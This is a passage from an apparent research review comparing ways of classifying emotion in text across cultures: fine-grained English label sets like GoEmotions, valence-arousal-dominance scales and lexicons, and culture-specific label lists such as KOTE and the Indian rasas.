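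The representations still contained the finer distinctions, however. A simple linear classifier trained on the representations recovered the 28 categories with a macro F1 of 0.36 to 0.40, while the six larger models scored only 0.21 to 0.29 when choosing from the full list. This gives some support to finer categories, because it suggests that a little training can bring out distinctions that a model does not use in its answers. In five of the six larger models, asking for one of the 28 categories and merging the answers into four sentiment classes also gave a higher F1 than asking for the sentiment directly. Users who need only the sentiment may therefore lose little by starting with the full list.

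The study did not test the largest models, because researchers usually can't see inside commercial systems. Scores did not rise steadily with size among the seven models it tested, but the range of sizes was narrow and the models were weak. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used Gemma and Mistral models because the Llama and Qwen models it tried recognised sentiment too poorly for its analysis. The two-group pattern also doesn't prove that the models make cruder distinctions than people. The human raters often disagreed about nervousness too, and Iyer and colleagues could not compare the models' confusions with the raters' because the study used only comments with a single agreed label.

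All the text was English. A model may separate nervousness from fear in English but not in Hausa, where it has far less text to learn from. If so, a finer list would work best for the writers whose text existing classifiers already label most accurately.

### Rare labels and divided raters

A longer list of emotions spreads the same texts over more labels, leaving some with very few. Of the 36,308 comments, 12,823 are neutral, while only 39 express grief, 51 pride and 88 relief. F1 falls as an emotion gets rarer. A classifier that found every case of grief but wrongly marked one in a hundred of the other comments as grief would score only about 0.18 on it. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction by language models, had the same problem. Its classifier also scored 0 on grief, and its main analyses merged the labels into families.

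*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trade-off in which more options allow a more accurate description but lower agreement between raters and may tire them. In GoEmotions, at least two raters shared a label on 94 per cent of comments, but three or more did so on only 31 per cent. Cohen's kappa averages 0.29 over the 27 emotions, ranging from 0.10 for grief to 0.75 for gratitude.

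Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from the raw ratings. Five raters read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and chose five different answers: excitement and joy, approval and relief, admiration, gratitude, and approval and desire. Only approval appeared twice, so it became the official label, although three of the five raters had not chosen it. Under the six-group rule, all five answers would count as joy. The longer list produced disagreement where the shorter one would have shown none, but it also recorded a real difference in how people read the comment.

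Kucharski also compared each rater with the final labels and found that BERT matched the labels better than 87 per cent of the raters did, so its score of 0.46 is better than it looks. But he points out that a model trained this way learns at best the researchers' rule for combining judgements and can't recover what the writer felt.

### Slang, sarcasm and missing context

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, had its workers check the labels on 1,000 random comments, and they found serious errors in 308. The Next Web (2022) reported examples, including "hell yeah my brother" labelled as annoyance, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love, and "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger. Surge AI blames the lack of context and the Indian raters' unfamiliarity with American slang, politics and Reddit jokes.

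The examples are convincing, but the 30 per cent figure and the explanation deserve some caution. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding errors. Its workers saw the existing labels and judged whether they were reasonable, rather than labelling the comments afresh. The company also gives no breakdown that would separate cultural misunderstanding from carelessness. For instance, calling two children "repulsive" is plain English, yet the official label was approval. Settling the matter would require giving the same comments to Indian and American raters under the same conditions and checking whether their disagreements cluster in slang and sarcasm.

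If Surge AI is even partly right, GoEmotions contains the kind of cross-cultural error that finer categories were supposed to fix. A reader who misunderstands the swearing in an excited comment about a game labels it "anger" even though "excitement" is on the list, and adding more categories can't correct that misunderstanding.

Some comments are unclear to everyone. Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023), in *Context Unlocks Emotions*, point out that "Noooo not the booze" could come from someone who has just spilled a drink, which suggests sadness or disappointment, or from someone choosing soda, which is neutral. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add a sentence or two to such comments to convey the emotion the raters had marked. This makes the text and label agree, but it assumes the label is right. If the raters misread a cheerful comment as annoyed, the model will write an annoyed sentence to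 match.

Shvets supplied context without starting from the Reddit raters' labels. For 100,000 of the invented lines, Mistral-7B wrote a short account of the situation and then reworded the line to make the emotion less obvious. For example, a frightened pilot's "I'm really scared right now" became a remark about not knowing what to do. Models that saw the context scored 0.72 on the reworded lines, against 0.69 for models that saw only the lines. The gain is small but consistent with the idea that context helps when the words alone are ambiguous. But the situations come from fiction summarised in English, and the labels come from a language model. Shvets acknowledges that such models often have an English-centred view of emotion. Someone who knows the local meaning of a greeting or a funeral custom might interpret the same context differently.

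### Twenty-seven English words

Even within English, two datasets can use the same emotion label for different things. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained one model with separate outputs for GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and XED's film subtitles, then ran all three outputs on the same 2,765 English texts from BRIGHTER. The BRIGHTER output marked 70.8 per cent of the texts as fearful, and the GoEmotions output marked 7.6 per cent.

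Much of the gap between the two outputs' fear probabilities came from how common fear was in each training set. The two outputs put the texts in nearly the same order from least to most fearful, so adjusting one of them could remove most of the gap. GoEmotions has a "nervousness" label that BRIGHTER lacks, which may be applied to many worried texts, but adding nervousness to fear barely changed the gap. This partly supports longer lists, since the extra label was not the cause.

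Surprise was harder to fix. The sentence "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won." ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise on the XED output and near the 5th on the BRIGHTER output. Adjusting thresholds can't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't change how each output ranks the sentences. When Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets from 2016 and 2017, one output showed more surprise in 2016 and the other showed more in 2017. If "surprise" varies this much among English datasets, a shared label is weak evidence that French or Tamil annotators mean the same thing by their translation of it.

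The list also reflects its origin in English Reddit comments. GoEmotions defines embarrassment as "self-consciousness, shame, or awkwardness", so shame and awkwardness share a label even in a community that treats shame as grave and awkwardness as trivial. GoEmotions dropped calmness because of how raters responded to those comments, and raters reading another community's writing might have kept it. Longing has no label and would probably go under desire. Adding English labels helps only if English has a word for the missing feeling, so some researchers take labels from other languages instead.

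A longer list of labels can still reveal cultural differences. In CEDAR, a 14-label test by Dai and colleagues, Japanese speakers could label their reaction to a cheek-to-cheek greeting as embarrassment, which is not among Ekman's six emotions.

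## The view that scales travel better than categories

The case for scales is that an English speaker and a Hausa speaker may agree that a feeling is unpleasant and agitated even if no emotion word in one language has an exact match in the other. A rater or classifier scores each text separately for valence (pleasantness), arousal (activation) and sometimes dominance (control). Nobody has to decide whether "anger" and its nearest Hausa equivalent cover the same feelings, and a feeling that English has no word for can still get a score.

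The comparison of emotion words in 2,474 languages supports this view, since valence and arousal separated emotions in every language family. In Barrett's theory, they are also the raw material from which people construct emotions. Scales can reduce some disagreements over labels too. In the example of the guest who wears black to a wedding, the American answer (sadness) and the Ethiopian answer (anger) would differ mainly in arousal.

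### Russell's circle and the third scale

In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle, with valence running from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Excitement is at the upper right, contentment at the lower right, sadness at the lower left, and anger and fear at the upper left. Similar feelings are close together, and opposite feelings are on opposite sides of the circle.

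*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) traces the scales to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words between opposites such as heavy and light or strong and weak. Three dimensions explained most of the ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. These correspond to valence, dominance and arousal. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) cites later work in which Osgood's group found similar dimensions in many language communities, and a 1989 study by Russell and others that recovered at least part of the circle in several languages.

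The circle does not separate anger from fear. Dai and colleagues sorted their 14 emotions into its four quarters, and anger, fear, disgust and pain all fell in the unpleasant, activated quarter. A moderator reading a threatening post needs to know whether its writer is angry or frightened. The dominance scale is meant to separate the two, because an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one. Entries from the NRC VAD lexicon, a large list of English words scored from −1 to 1 on all three scales, illustrate this.

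| Word | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | −0.67 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| fear | −0.85 | 0.68 | −0.41 |
| sadness | −0.90 | −0.42 | −0.67 |
| contentment | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Anger and fear are only about 0.2 apart on valence and arousal together, but they are 0.73 apart on dominance, on opposite sides of the middle. Sadness is as unpleasant as fear but much less activated. The lexicon scores that *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives as an example put contentment slightly on the active side, although Russell's circle treats it as calm. This may be because a word's associations need not match the feeling it names.

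### How words get their scores

Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada built the first version of the lexicon, with about 20,000 words, using a method called best-worst scaling. Raters see four words at a time and choose the ones that rank highest and lowest on a scale. For example, if the scale is arousal and the words are "party", "exercise", "negligent" and "flower", a rater who picks "party" as the most active and "flower" as the least settles five of the six possible comparisons with two choices, leaving only the one between "exercise" and "negligent".

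A word's score is the share of times raters chose it as highest minus the share of times they chose it as lowest. If "party" came up eight times and raters chose it as the most active six times and as the least active never, its score would be 0.75. Choosing between words takes less effort than picking a number and avoids the problem that one person's 7 is another person's 5. The sets of four also save much work, since comparing every possible pair of 20,000 words would take about 200 million judgements. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, reported much more reliable scores than those in earlier lists, but also significant differences between demographic groups in how they understood the three scales.

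The 2025 version has 55,001 entries, about 10,000 of them phrases. For the new entries, Mohammad went back to a rating scale, with seven points from −3 to 3, and averaged the answers of about eight people per term. When he repeatedly split each term's raters into two halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance. However, about 95 per cent of the raters lived in the United States, and the instructions asked for the answer most English speakers would agree with. Another panel like this one would therefore give nearly the same scores, but a panel in Lagos might not.

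To score a text, a program looks up each word, adds the scores and divides by the number of words. Like any word-list method, this can misjudge a sentence. "I expected sadness and found contentment" ends happily, but if we count only the two emotion words, its valence is the average of −0.90 and 0.75, or about −0.07, which is almost neutral. Mohammad warns against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from the scores of its words, and recommends comparing large amounts of text instead.

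### Models that predict scores directly

A fine-tuned model can use context. Developers make it return scores by replacing the part that chooses a label with one that outputs numbers, then training it on rated texts. Mendes and Martins (2023), in *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers*, trained a single model this way on 34 datasets in 13 languages, containing about 98,000 words and 31,000 short texts. Speakers of each language had rated the items, so the scores weren't copied from English. The researchers trained on half of each dataset, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

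More recent results come from SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on the same data. Task 2 in 2026 used short texts by American service workers, who described how they felt and rated their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system using GPT-5 that came first overall in predicting these ratings. The table gives correlations with the workers' ratings.

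| Test | Languages | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendes and Martins, best model | 13 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| SemEval-2026 Task 2, simple BERT baseline | English | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| SemEval-2026 Task 2, Hryhoryeva and colleagues | English | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first consists mostly of single words, which are easier to rate than texts. In the second, systems also had to match what the writers felt, which readers might not be able to tell. But arousal is harder than valence in both. In *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), Tee added the NRC VAD word scores to a trained model and reached an average correlation of 0.547 over the two scales, so the old word list still has some use as one input to a model.

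Hryhoryeva and colleagues, who built the winning system, tried two ways of getting valence and arousal scores from a language model. They asked for the scores directly, and they separately asked for an emotion word, which they converted into scores. Asking directly did no better, and the final system used the words. If converting English emotion words is the best way to get scores from a language model, the scores may reflect the boundaries between those words, which would weaken the case for scales over categories.

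There is less evidence on dominance, the scale that separates anger from fear. The SemEval tasks left it out. *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, a 2025 study, compared language models' ratings of English words with people's, and the models generally matched people better on valence and arousal than on dominance.

### Errors in nine languages

*SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) covered nine languages. Systems scored the feeling towards a named target, such as the food in a restaurant review, on valence and arousal scales from 1 to 9. The organisers reported one combined error for both scales, so the results can't be separated by scale. The error is roughly the typical distance, in scale points, between a system's pair of scores and the average of five human raters.

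For reviews and financial reports, the best systems had errors of 0.48 to 0.93 in Chinese, 0.56 to 0.66 in Japanese, 1.10 to 1.24 in English, 1.19 in Ukrainian, 1.22 in Russian and 1.53 in Tatar. Systems are unlikely to be twice as good at judging emotion in Chinese as in English. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), who built these datasets, note in *DimABSA* that the Chinese and Japanese scores are more tightly clustered than those in the other languages, so a system can get a low error by guessing near the middle.

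For the posts about politics and the environment, we can correct for this. *DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages and spreads of the scores, which we can use to calculate the error of a program that gives every post its language's average score. The last column divides the best system's error by that program's error, so lower is better.

| Language | Best system | Always guessing the average | Ratio |
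|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1.10 | 2.64 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| German | 1.34 | 2.27 | 0.59 |
| English | 1.47 | 2.41 | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 1.80 | 2.88 | 0.62 |

The ratios are approximate, because the spreads describe each whole dataset and the systems' errors only its test portion. The raw error in Swahili is more than three times the error in Chinese, but the ratio is only about 30 per cent higher, and the ratio for English is no better than for Swahili. Part of the difficulty with English may be that systems were trained on one source and tested on Reddit posts. The Nigerian Pidgin posts are easier to place on a scale because they come from an election and most of them are clearly for or against someone.

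Models not trained on a language's ratings did much worse. Even with sixteen examples in the prompt, GPT-5 mini had an error of 1.49 on the Chinese posts and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.28, both worse than always guessing the average. These two models, which newer ones have since replaced, probably struggled more with how the raters used the numbers than with understanding Chinese. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a single worked example cut GPT-5 mini's average error from 2.76 to 2.15.

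The Tatar result is weak evidence about Tatar culture. The organisers translated Russian reviews into Tatar by machine, and a native speaker corrected 45.5 per cent of them. The published figures for disagreement between raters are identical for Russian, Tatar and Ukrainian, which suggests that the organisers reused the Russian scores for the other two languages. If so, this is label projection, with numerical scores instead of category labels, and the larger error in Tatar comes from the systems handling Tatar less well or from flaws in the translation.

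People also find arousal harder to judge. When five people rated English laptop reviews, their typical distance from the group's average was 1.55 points for valence and 2.29 for arousal. For the Russian reviews, the distances were 1.03 and 2.04. Lee and colleagues write that agreement was consistently lower on arousal than on valence, but it was slightly higher on arousal in their Chinese and Japanese financial reports, perhaps because such reports rarely use excited language. The Swahili raters were typically almost three points from their group's average on both measures, a large distance on a nine-point scale.

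### Polarity is valence cut into three

Lee and colleagues also turned their valence scores into polarity labels, with scores above 5.5 labeled positive, those below 4.5 negative, and the rest neutral. Polarity is therefore the same measurement with less detail. A program that mistakes the sarcastic "Yay, cold McDonald's" for delight will give it a high valence score and a positive label, so switching between the two outputs does not fix the error.

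Cutting the scale into categories hides small errors, which is one reason polarity classifiers score well, but it also turns small differences near a boundary into different labels. In *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), the remark that a product does everything it should has a valence of 5.67, just inside the positive range. Suppose people in another country find the remark equally pleasant but give ratings half as far from the midpoint of 5. Their score would be about 5.3 and the label "neutral". A comparison of the two countries would then show fewer satisfied customers in the second, although customers in both felt the same.

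Measuring polarity or valence also assumes that good and bad feelings lie on one line, so that more of one means less of the other. Becker and colleagues explain that the average valence towards the US Environmental Protection Agency in the English posts was 4.96 because some posts were supportive and others hostile. Reported alone, that average would look like indifference.

### Mixed feelings

A person can also feel good and bad at once. Parents may be proud and sad on the day a child leaves for university, and their valence score has to fall near the middle, next to the scores of people who feel nothing in particular. Arousal may separate the two groups if the parents are agitated, but not if they are quietly wistful.

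This may affect some cultures more than others. Earlier surveys had found that Americans who reported more pleasant feelings tended to report fewer unpleasant ones, and that this pattern was weaker or absent in some East Asian samples. Miyamoto, Uchida and Ellsworth (2010) instead collected particular situations that had given Japanese and American people mixed feelings, then asked other people in both countries how they would feel in them. Japanese respondents reported more mixed feelings than Americans in the mainly pleasant situations, but the two groups did not differ in the mainly unpleasant ones.

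The finding is narrower than the common claim that East Asians feel good and bad together, and students in two countries can't represent East and West as a whole. But it points to a specific error in reading valence scores. If a Japanese writer describes a success with some unease, a single valence score will be lower than an American's for a similar success, and a reader may conclude that the Japanese writer was less happy, when the writer may have been just as happy and also a little worried.

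Defenders of scales can address this by scoring pleasant and unpleasant feeling separately, each from none to very strong. The proud parents would then score high on both and the indifferent reader low on both. Rating each target separately, as Task 3 did, also helps when a reviewer loved the food and hated the service, but not when both feelings concern the same event. Using two scores gives raters more work, and existing single-valence data can't be converted.

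### Wanting to be calm, and thinking well of shame

Two cultures can place a feeling at the same point on the circle but value it differently. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes how people actually feel from how they would like to feel, which she calls ideal affect. Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) found that European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement and similar states more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and that Hong Kong Chinese and Asian Americans valued calm more than European Americans did. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for how participants actually felt.

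This finding undermines a common use of the scales, though not the scales themselves, which Tsai's group used to describe the difference. A well-being app that treats pleasant, high-arousal messages as the goal would mark a contented user in Hong Kong as falling short. Models may add to this problem, since those that Dai and colleagues tested gave too many high-arousal answers.

Shame is a harder case because its position on the valence scale may vary by culture. Havaldar and colleagues cite research finding that people in East Asian cultures express shame more openly than people in Western cultures and regard it as more desirable. They therefore expected English "shame" to have a lower valence than its Japanese counterpart, but their test of whether a multilingual model reflects this was inconclusive.

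Whether the valence of shame really differs across cultures depends on what valence means. A person can find shame painful and still think it right to feel it. The instructions for the NRC VAD lexicon combine these two judgments, defining the positive end of the scale as including pleasure and happiness but also goodness, greatness and superiority. A Japanese rater who follows them could score shame higher than an American without finding it any less painful. Asking raters separately how a feeling feels and whether it is good to have would remove the ambiguity. Still, if shame is less negative in one country than in another, scores can record that difference and the label "shame" alone can't.

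### Does a 7 mean the same everywhere?

Valence scores are hard to compare between countries. In Becker and colleagues' data, positive posts about the environment had an average valence of 7.05 in English and 6.07 in Chinese, and negative posts averaged 2.84 in English and 3.89 in Chinese. The Chinese writers may have felt less strongly, or felt as strongly and expressed it more mildly. The Chinese raters may also have avoided the ends of the scale. The English posts came largely from Reddit and the Chinese ones from Threads, and the two sites may attract different people or arguments.

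Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people in one culture may keep their ratings near the middle of the scale while people in another spread them out, and that researchers still need to test whether the scales work the same way in each group. Such a test would need people in both countries to rate the same texts. Without it, they recommend treating results as comparisons between combinations of language, community and type of text.

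The usual reply is to standardise each score by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The English data have an average valence of 5.18 and a standard deviation of about 2.08, so a post at 7.05 is 0.90 standard deviations above average. The Chinese data have an average of 5.02 and a standard deviation of about 1.04, so a post at 6.07 is 1.01 standard deviations above average. After standardising, positive posts in the two languages look about equally positive. This is right if the raters only used the numbers differently. But if Chinese writers really felt less strongly, standardising has erased a true difference, and we can't determine which happened from the scores alone. Standardising is safe for following one community over time or ranking its posts, but not for deciding which of two countries is happier.

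Differences in how people use the scale aren't only a matter of nationality. After Mendes and Martins rescaled every dataset to run from 0 to 1, average arousal was 0.51 in one English collection and 0.29 in another, which consisted of Facebook posts.

### Scores translated from English

Many lexicons outside English avoid the problem of unequal scales by copying the English scores. Mohammad used Google Translate in 2022 to translate the English words in the NRC VAD lexicon into more than 100 other languages. On the lexicon's home page, *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2018), he justifies this by saying that most such scores are stable across languages, but admits that some translations may be wrong or may just be the English word in another script.

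*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024), which compared Twitter with the Chinese platform Weibo, treats giving a word and its translation the same score as an advantage, because differences between American and Chinese raters can't distort the comparison. But this also keeps those differences out of the results. Shame, for example, is scored as equally unpleasant in both languages, whatever Chinese speakers think. If the translations are sound, the comparison can show that Weibo users choose calmer words than Twitter users, but not whether a Chinese reader finds those words as calm as an American reader finds the English ones.

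Locally rated lists are a better answer, and they exist in at least a dozen languages, including Polish, Croatian, Turkish and Finnish. Sikora and colleagues used three of them, in English, Polish and French, to test how closely the scales agree. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space where words used in similar ways lie close together. For each language, they used the local ratings to find the direction in which a scale such as valence rises fastest. They then measured the angle between the directions in two languages, scored so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

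| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

Each range is a 95 per cent confidence interval. All the pairs agree far more than they would by chance, which supports the view that scales carry over. Between English and Polish, valence carries over best and dominance worst. Valence has no clear lead in the French comparisons, but those estimates are less precise because the French list has only about 1,000 words, against nearly 14,000 in English.

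The researchers also looked at which words accounted for the differences between the directions. High arousal was more associated with killing and hospital stays in Polish, and with sightseeing and bright colours in English. Dominance was more associated with monarchs and warlords in Polish, and with kitchens, meals and beds in English. These differences don't necessarily reflect national character, because the three lexicons contain different words and the embeddings come from different texts. Sikora and colleagues warn that several of the clusters reflect quirks of the texts. All three countries are Western, so the study can't show how well the scales carry over to Hausa or Japanese.

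### Are two or three scales enough?

Fontaine, Scherer and colleagues argued in *The World of Emotions Is Not Two-Dimensional* (2007) that valence and arousal leave out too much. They asked speakers of English, French and Dutch how well 144 features, such as bodily changes, urges to act and judgements of the event, applied to 24 emotion words. They needed four dimensions to describe the differences between the words: in order of importance, pleasantness (valence), control, activation (arousal) and unpredictability, which mainly distinguishes surprise from the other emotions. On this evidence, a system that reports only valence and arousal leaves out control, which is more important than arousal.

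Researchers also dispute whether the three usual scales are the right ones. *Ousiometrics* (2021) shows that they aren't independent in the NRC VAD lexicon, where pleasant words also tend to be powerful, and proposes power, danger and structure instead. These scales describe the same words along different axes, so they may be clearer without adding information.

Supporters can accept all of this and add scales, since their argument doesn't require exactly two. But the added scales seem to carry over less well. Valence has the best agreement among raters and the most support across languages, but it can't distinguish anger from fear or sadness. Dominance can separate anger from fear, but it had the lowest agreement between English and Polish and the worst match between language models and people. Adding scales to make the distinctions that a list of emotions makes also brings back some of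 the cultural variation the scales were meant to avoid.

Some disagreements would remain however many scales were used. Happiness and embarrassment, the two majority answers to the cheek-to-cheek greeting, are in opposite quarters of Russell's circle. A Japanese speaker and a Swahili speaker can understand the valence scale in the same way and still put the greeting at opposite ends of it. Dai and colleagues chose their final situations partly because the provisional answers in different languages fell into different quarters, so their test concentrates on cases where people disagree about whether an event is pleasant or exciting.

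## The view that each culture needs its own labels and judges

A classifier can give only the answers its designers built into it. Designers who choose a list of emotions before reading any texts will take the words from a language they know, and everyone else's feelings then have to fit those words. Supporters of this view think longer English lists and shared scales don't solve this problem. They want the community whose writing the classifier will label to supply both the emotion words and the people who judge the texts.

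### Words without an English equivalent

In *Situation Based Emotion Frames and the Cultural Construction of Emotions* (1981), the anthropologist Catherine Lutz described how people on Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll, talked about emotion. Americans in an earlier study had described emotions mainly as events in the body. For example, 72 per cent of the 50 asked about anger agreed that their blood pressure went up. Ifaluk people instead defined emotion words by the situations in which people feel those emotions.

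One of these words is *song*, which Lutz translates as justified anger. People feel it when someone breaks a shared rule, even if nobody is harmed. Examples include spreading false gossip, refusing a legitimate request and walking upright in front of the men's house. Americans also use "anger" for the feeling of being kept from something they want, even by their own lack of ability. On Ifaluk, a person frustrated by a rule that everyone accepts feels *ngush* instead. According to Peaceful Societies, a website that hosts some of Lutz's work, there are other words for annoyance at sickness and at small, recurring irritations. Lutz concluded that even "justified anger" is a misleading translation of *song*, because it suggests that the two words refer to the same things.

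Another Ifaluk word is *fago*. According to the University of Geneva's *Emotions of the World, a World of Emotions*, it combines compassion, affection and sadness, and people feel it when someone they love is vulnerable or suffering, especially someone of lower rank.

Such words also exist outside small islands. In *Human emotions*, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka (1986) proposed defining emotion words with a small set of simple concepts that she believes all languages share. She defines the Polish verb *tęsknić* roughly as "I am far away from someone, I felt something good when I was with them, and I want to be with them." In *“Sadness” and “anger” in Russian* (1998), she argues that even "sad" and "angry" have no exact Russian equivalents.

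A classifier limited to Ekman's six emotions would probably treat three of these words as follows:

| Word | Likely label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *song* (Ifaluk) | anger | that someone has broken a shared rule |
| *fago* (Ifaluk) | sadness | the affection and the wish to care |
| *tęsknić* (Polish) | sadness | the good memory and the wish to be together |

A count of "angry" messages on Ifaluk would not show whether the islanders were condemning one another or were irritable because they had colds. Allowing several labels per message helps only a little. "Caring" plus "sadness" would fit *fago*, but also a writer who is looking after a friend and is sad about a football result.

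Wierzbicka (1992), in *Talking about emotions*, argues that happiness, fear and anger are cultural artefacts of English, just as *song* is an artefact of Ifaluk. If Ifaluk developers had built the standard classifier and Americans had to use it, *song* would not describe a customer shouting at a printer, because no one has broken a rule. The classifier might instead choose the word for small recurring irritations, which the customer could reasonably say is far too mild.

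### Feelings between people

The psychologist Batja Mesquita makes a related argument about what emotions are. According to *how universal are our emotions* (2022), a short piece on her book *Between Us*, the Japanese word *haji* covers both shame and embarrassment. The Bedouin *hasham* also covers shyness and respectability, and *bētang*, used by the Ilongot of the Philippines, covers all four plus awe and obedience. If a form lists shame and embarrassment separately, a Japanese annotator has to make a distinction that *haji* does not require.

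Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2022) describes Mesquita's view that the West tends to see emotions as happening mainly inside a person, while most other cultures see them as happening between people and depending on the situation. If she is right, what the writer feels inside may be the wrong thing to ask annotators about many texts, whatever labels they use.

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion leads to a similar conclusion about annotators. In *Emotion Perception as Conceptual Synchrony* (2018), Gendron and Barrett argue that perceiving someone's emotion depends on sharing concepts with them, and they object to treating it like perceiving an object. On this account, an annotator who lacks the writer's concepts will supply different ones.

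This view is compatible with a role for biology in emotion. Mesquita and Boiger (2014) accept that biology constrains emotions. Lindquist and colleagues (2022) propose that shared neural mechanisms regulate the body and its actions, while categories such as anger and joy are cultural artefacts that people pass on.

Critics can object that people may have a feeling without having a word for it. Most English speakers will recognise *tęsknić* from its definition, and Ekman could place *song* in the anger family as a variation with a moral theme. Lutz herself expected many of the situations that people group under one emotion word to be the same everywhere. Supporters of local labels can accept all this and still argue that annotators will guess some answers if the labels they are given divide up experience differently from their own words.

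### A list made from Korean words

KOTE, a dataset of 50,000 Korean online comments, is the most developed attempt to put this view into practice. Jeon, Lee and Kim built a Korean list of emotion labels for it instead of relying on machine translations of GoEmotions, as researchers often do when they analyse Korean text (*User Guide for KOTE*, 2024).

The team began with 3,017 Korean expressions for emotions. For 1,787 of these, it took word embeddings from a model trained on sources such as the Korean Wikipedia, then used a clustering program to group words with similar embeddings. Because the result could depend on the program's settings, the team tried 21,600 combinations. The most likely number of groups was 30, followed by 136. The team chose 136 because it thought 30 was too few to represent emotion. It then dropped groups that made no sense and split those that mixed opposites such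 as joy and sadness, which left 43 emotions.

The words are therefore Korean, but the length of the list depends a good deal on the researchers' judgement. Some of the labels have no close match in GoEmotions, such as *bijangham* (solemn resolve) and *seoreoum* (a sorrow listed separately from plain sadness). The list also includes all six of Ekman's emotions. This modestly supports Ekman's view because nobody added them deliberately, although the researchers who interpreted the groups knew the psychological literature and chose the English translations.

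A classifier trained on KOTE reached an F1 of 0.56, against 0.41 for an existing model trained on translated GoEmotions. This gap can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the two models also differ in their texts and annotators. *User Guide for KOTE* (2022), an earlier version of the article, acknowledges that scores on different lists are hard to compare. KOTE's rules also attach nearly 8 of the 44 possible labels (the 43 emotions and "no emotion") to the average comment, so a program that gave every comment every label would already score up to about 0.30. Isolating the effect of the list would require the same Korean annotators to label the same comments with both sets of words.

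A local list of labels also does not solve the problem of rare labels. In the 2022 version, the F1 was 0.08 for shame and 0.00 for guilt.

*Decoding the Poetic Language of Emotion in Korean Modern Poetry* (Lim, Ji and Kim, 2025) applied KOTE's labels to 483 poems by five Korean poets, mostly from the early and middle twentieth century. Models trained on general text scored a micro F1 of 0.34, while a model trained first on general text and then on the poems scored 0.60. Because both the language and the labels were Korean, much of the difficulty came from the poems' period and genre.

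### The nine rasas

Indian researchers had a much older list available. The *Natyashastra*, a treatise on the performing arts, names eight *rasas*, and later scholars added peace as a ninth. *Characterizing functional brain networks and emotional centers based on Rasa theory* (2018) dates the treatise to the second century. *Linguistically-Informed Neural Architectures for Lexical, Syntactic and Semantic Tasks in Sanskrit* (2023) explains a rasa as a heightened emotional response to a text, so it is something the audience feels. Each rasa arises from a "dominant state". For example, sorrow gives rise to *karuna*, the rasa of pathos.

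The eight dominant states are love, mirth, sorrow, anger, energy, terror, disgust and astonishment. Six of them look like Ekman's six, although the list is some 1,800 years older. Wierzbicka's objection applies here too, because the resemblance is between Ekman's words and English translations of the Sanskrit ones.

English translations of the rasas vary. *Poem Emotion Recognition Corpus (PERC)* presents a collection of poems labelled with nine emotions based on the rasas: love, sadness, anger, hate, fear, surprise, courage, joy and peace. "Hate" appears to stand for *bibhatsa*, which other writers translate as disgust. Lim and colleagues report that the collection has 736 poems, all in English. The corpus therefore applies Indian categories to English text, the reverse of the usual borrowing, but annotators who see only the word "hate" are not using the Indian category.

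There is little evidence on how well models classify text by rasa. In a test on Hindi song lyrics using all nine rasas, the best classifier, an older type called a support vector machine, was right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random guessing. This figure is an accuracy score, not an F1.

Not every Hindi dataset uses the rasas as labels. For *BHAAV* (Kumar, Chugh and colleagues, 2019), three native speakers labeled 20,304 sentences from Hindi short stories as anger, joy, sadness, suspense or neutral. Suspense is neither a rasa nor one of Ekman's six basic emotions, but it is useful for mystery stories.

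### Letting writers choose the word

Researchers can also avoid importing a list of emotions by working without a fixed list. For *MASIVE* (2024), Deas, Turcan and colleagues collected Reddit posts in English and Spanish in which people name their own feelings. They searched for phrases such as "I feel happy and", noted the adjective that came next, and searched again with that adjective in place of "happy". After four rounds they had about 1,600 words in English and 1,000 in Spanish. Native speakers who checked samples judged that 88 per cent of the English words and 72 per cent of the Spanish ones described a feeling or mood.

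To test a model, the team hides the word a writer used for their feeling and asks the model to supply it. In one post, an applicant wait-listed by four law schools felt "discouraged", so the answer "disappointed" counts as wrong. A Spanish adjective with the wrong grammatical gender also counts as wrong. The scores below are for mT5, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, after training on the posts.

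| Hidden words | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
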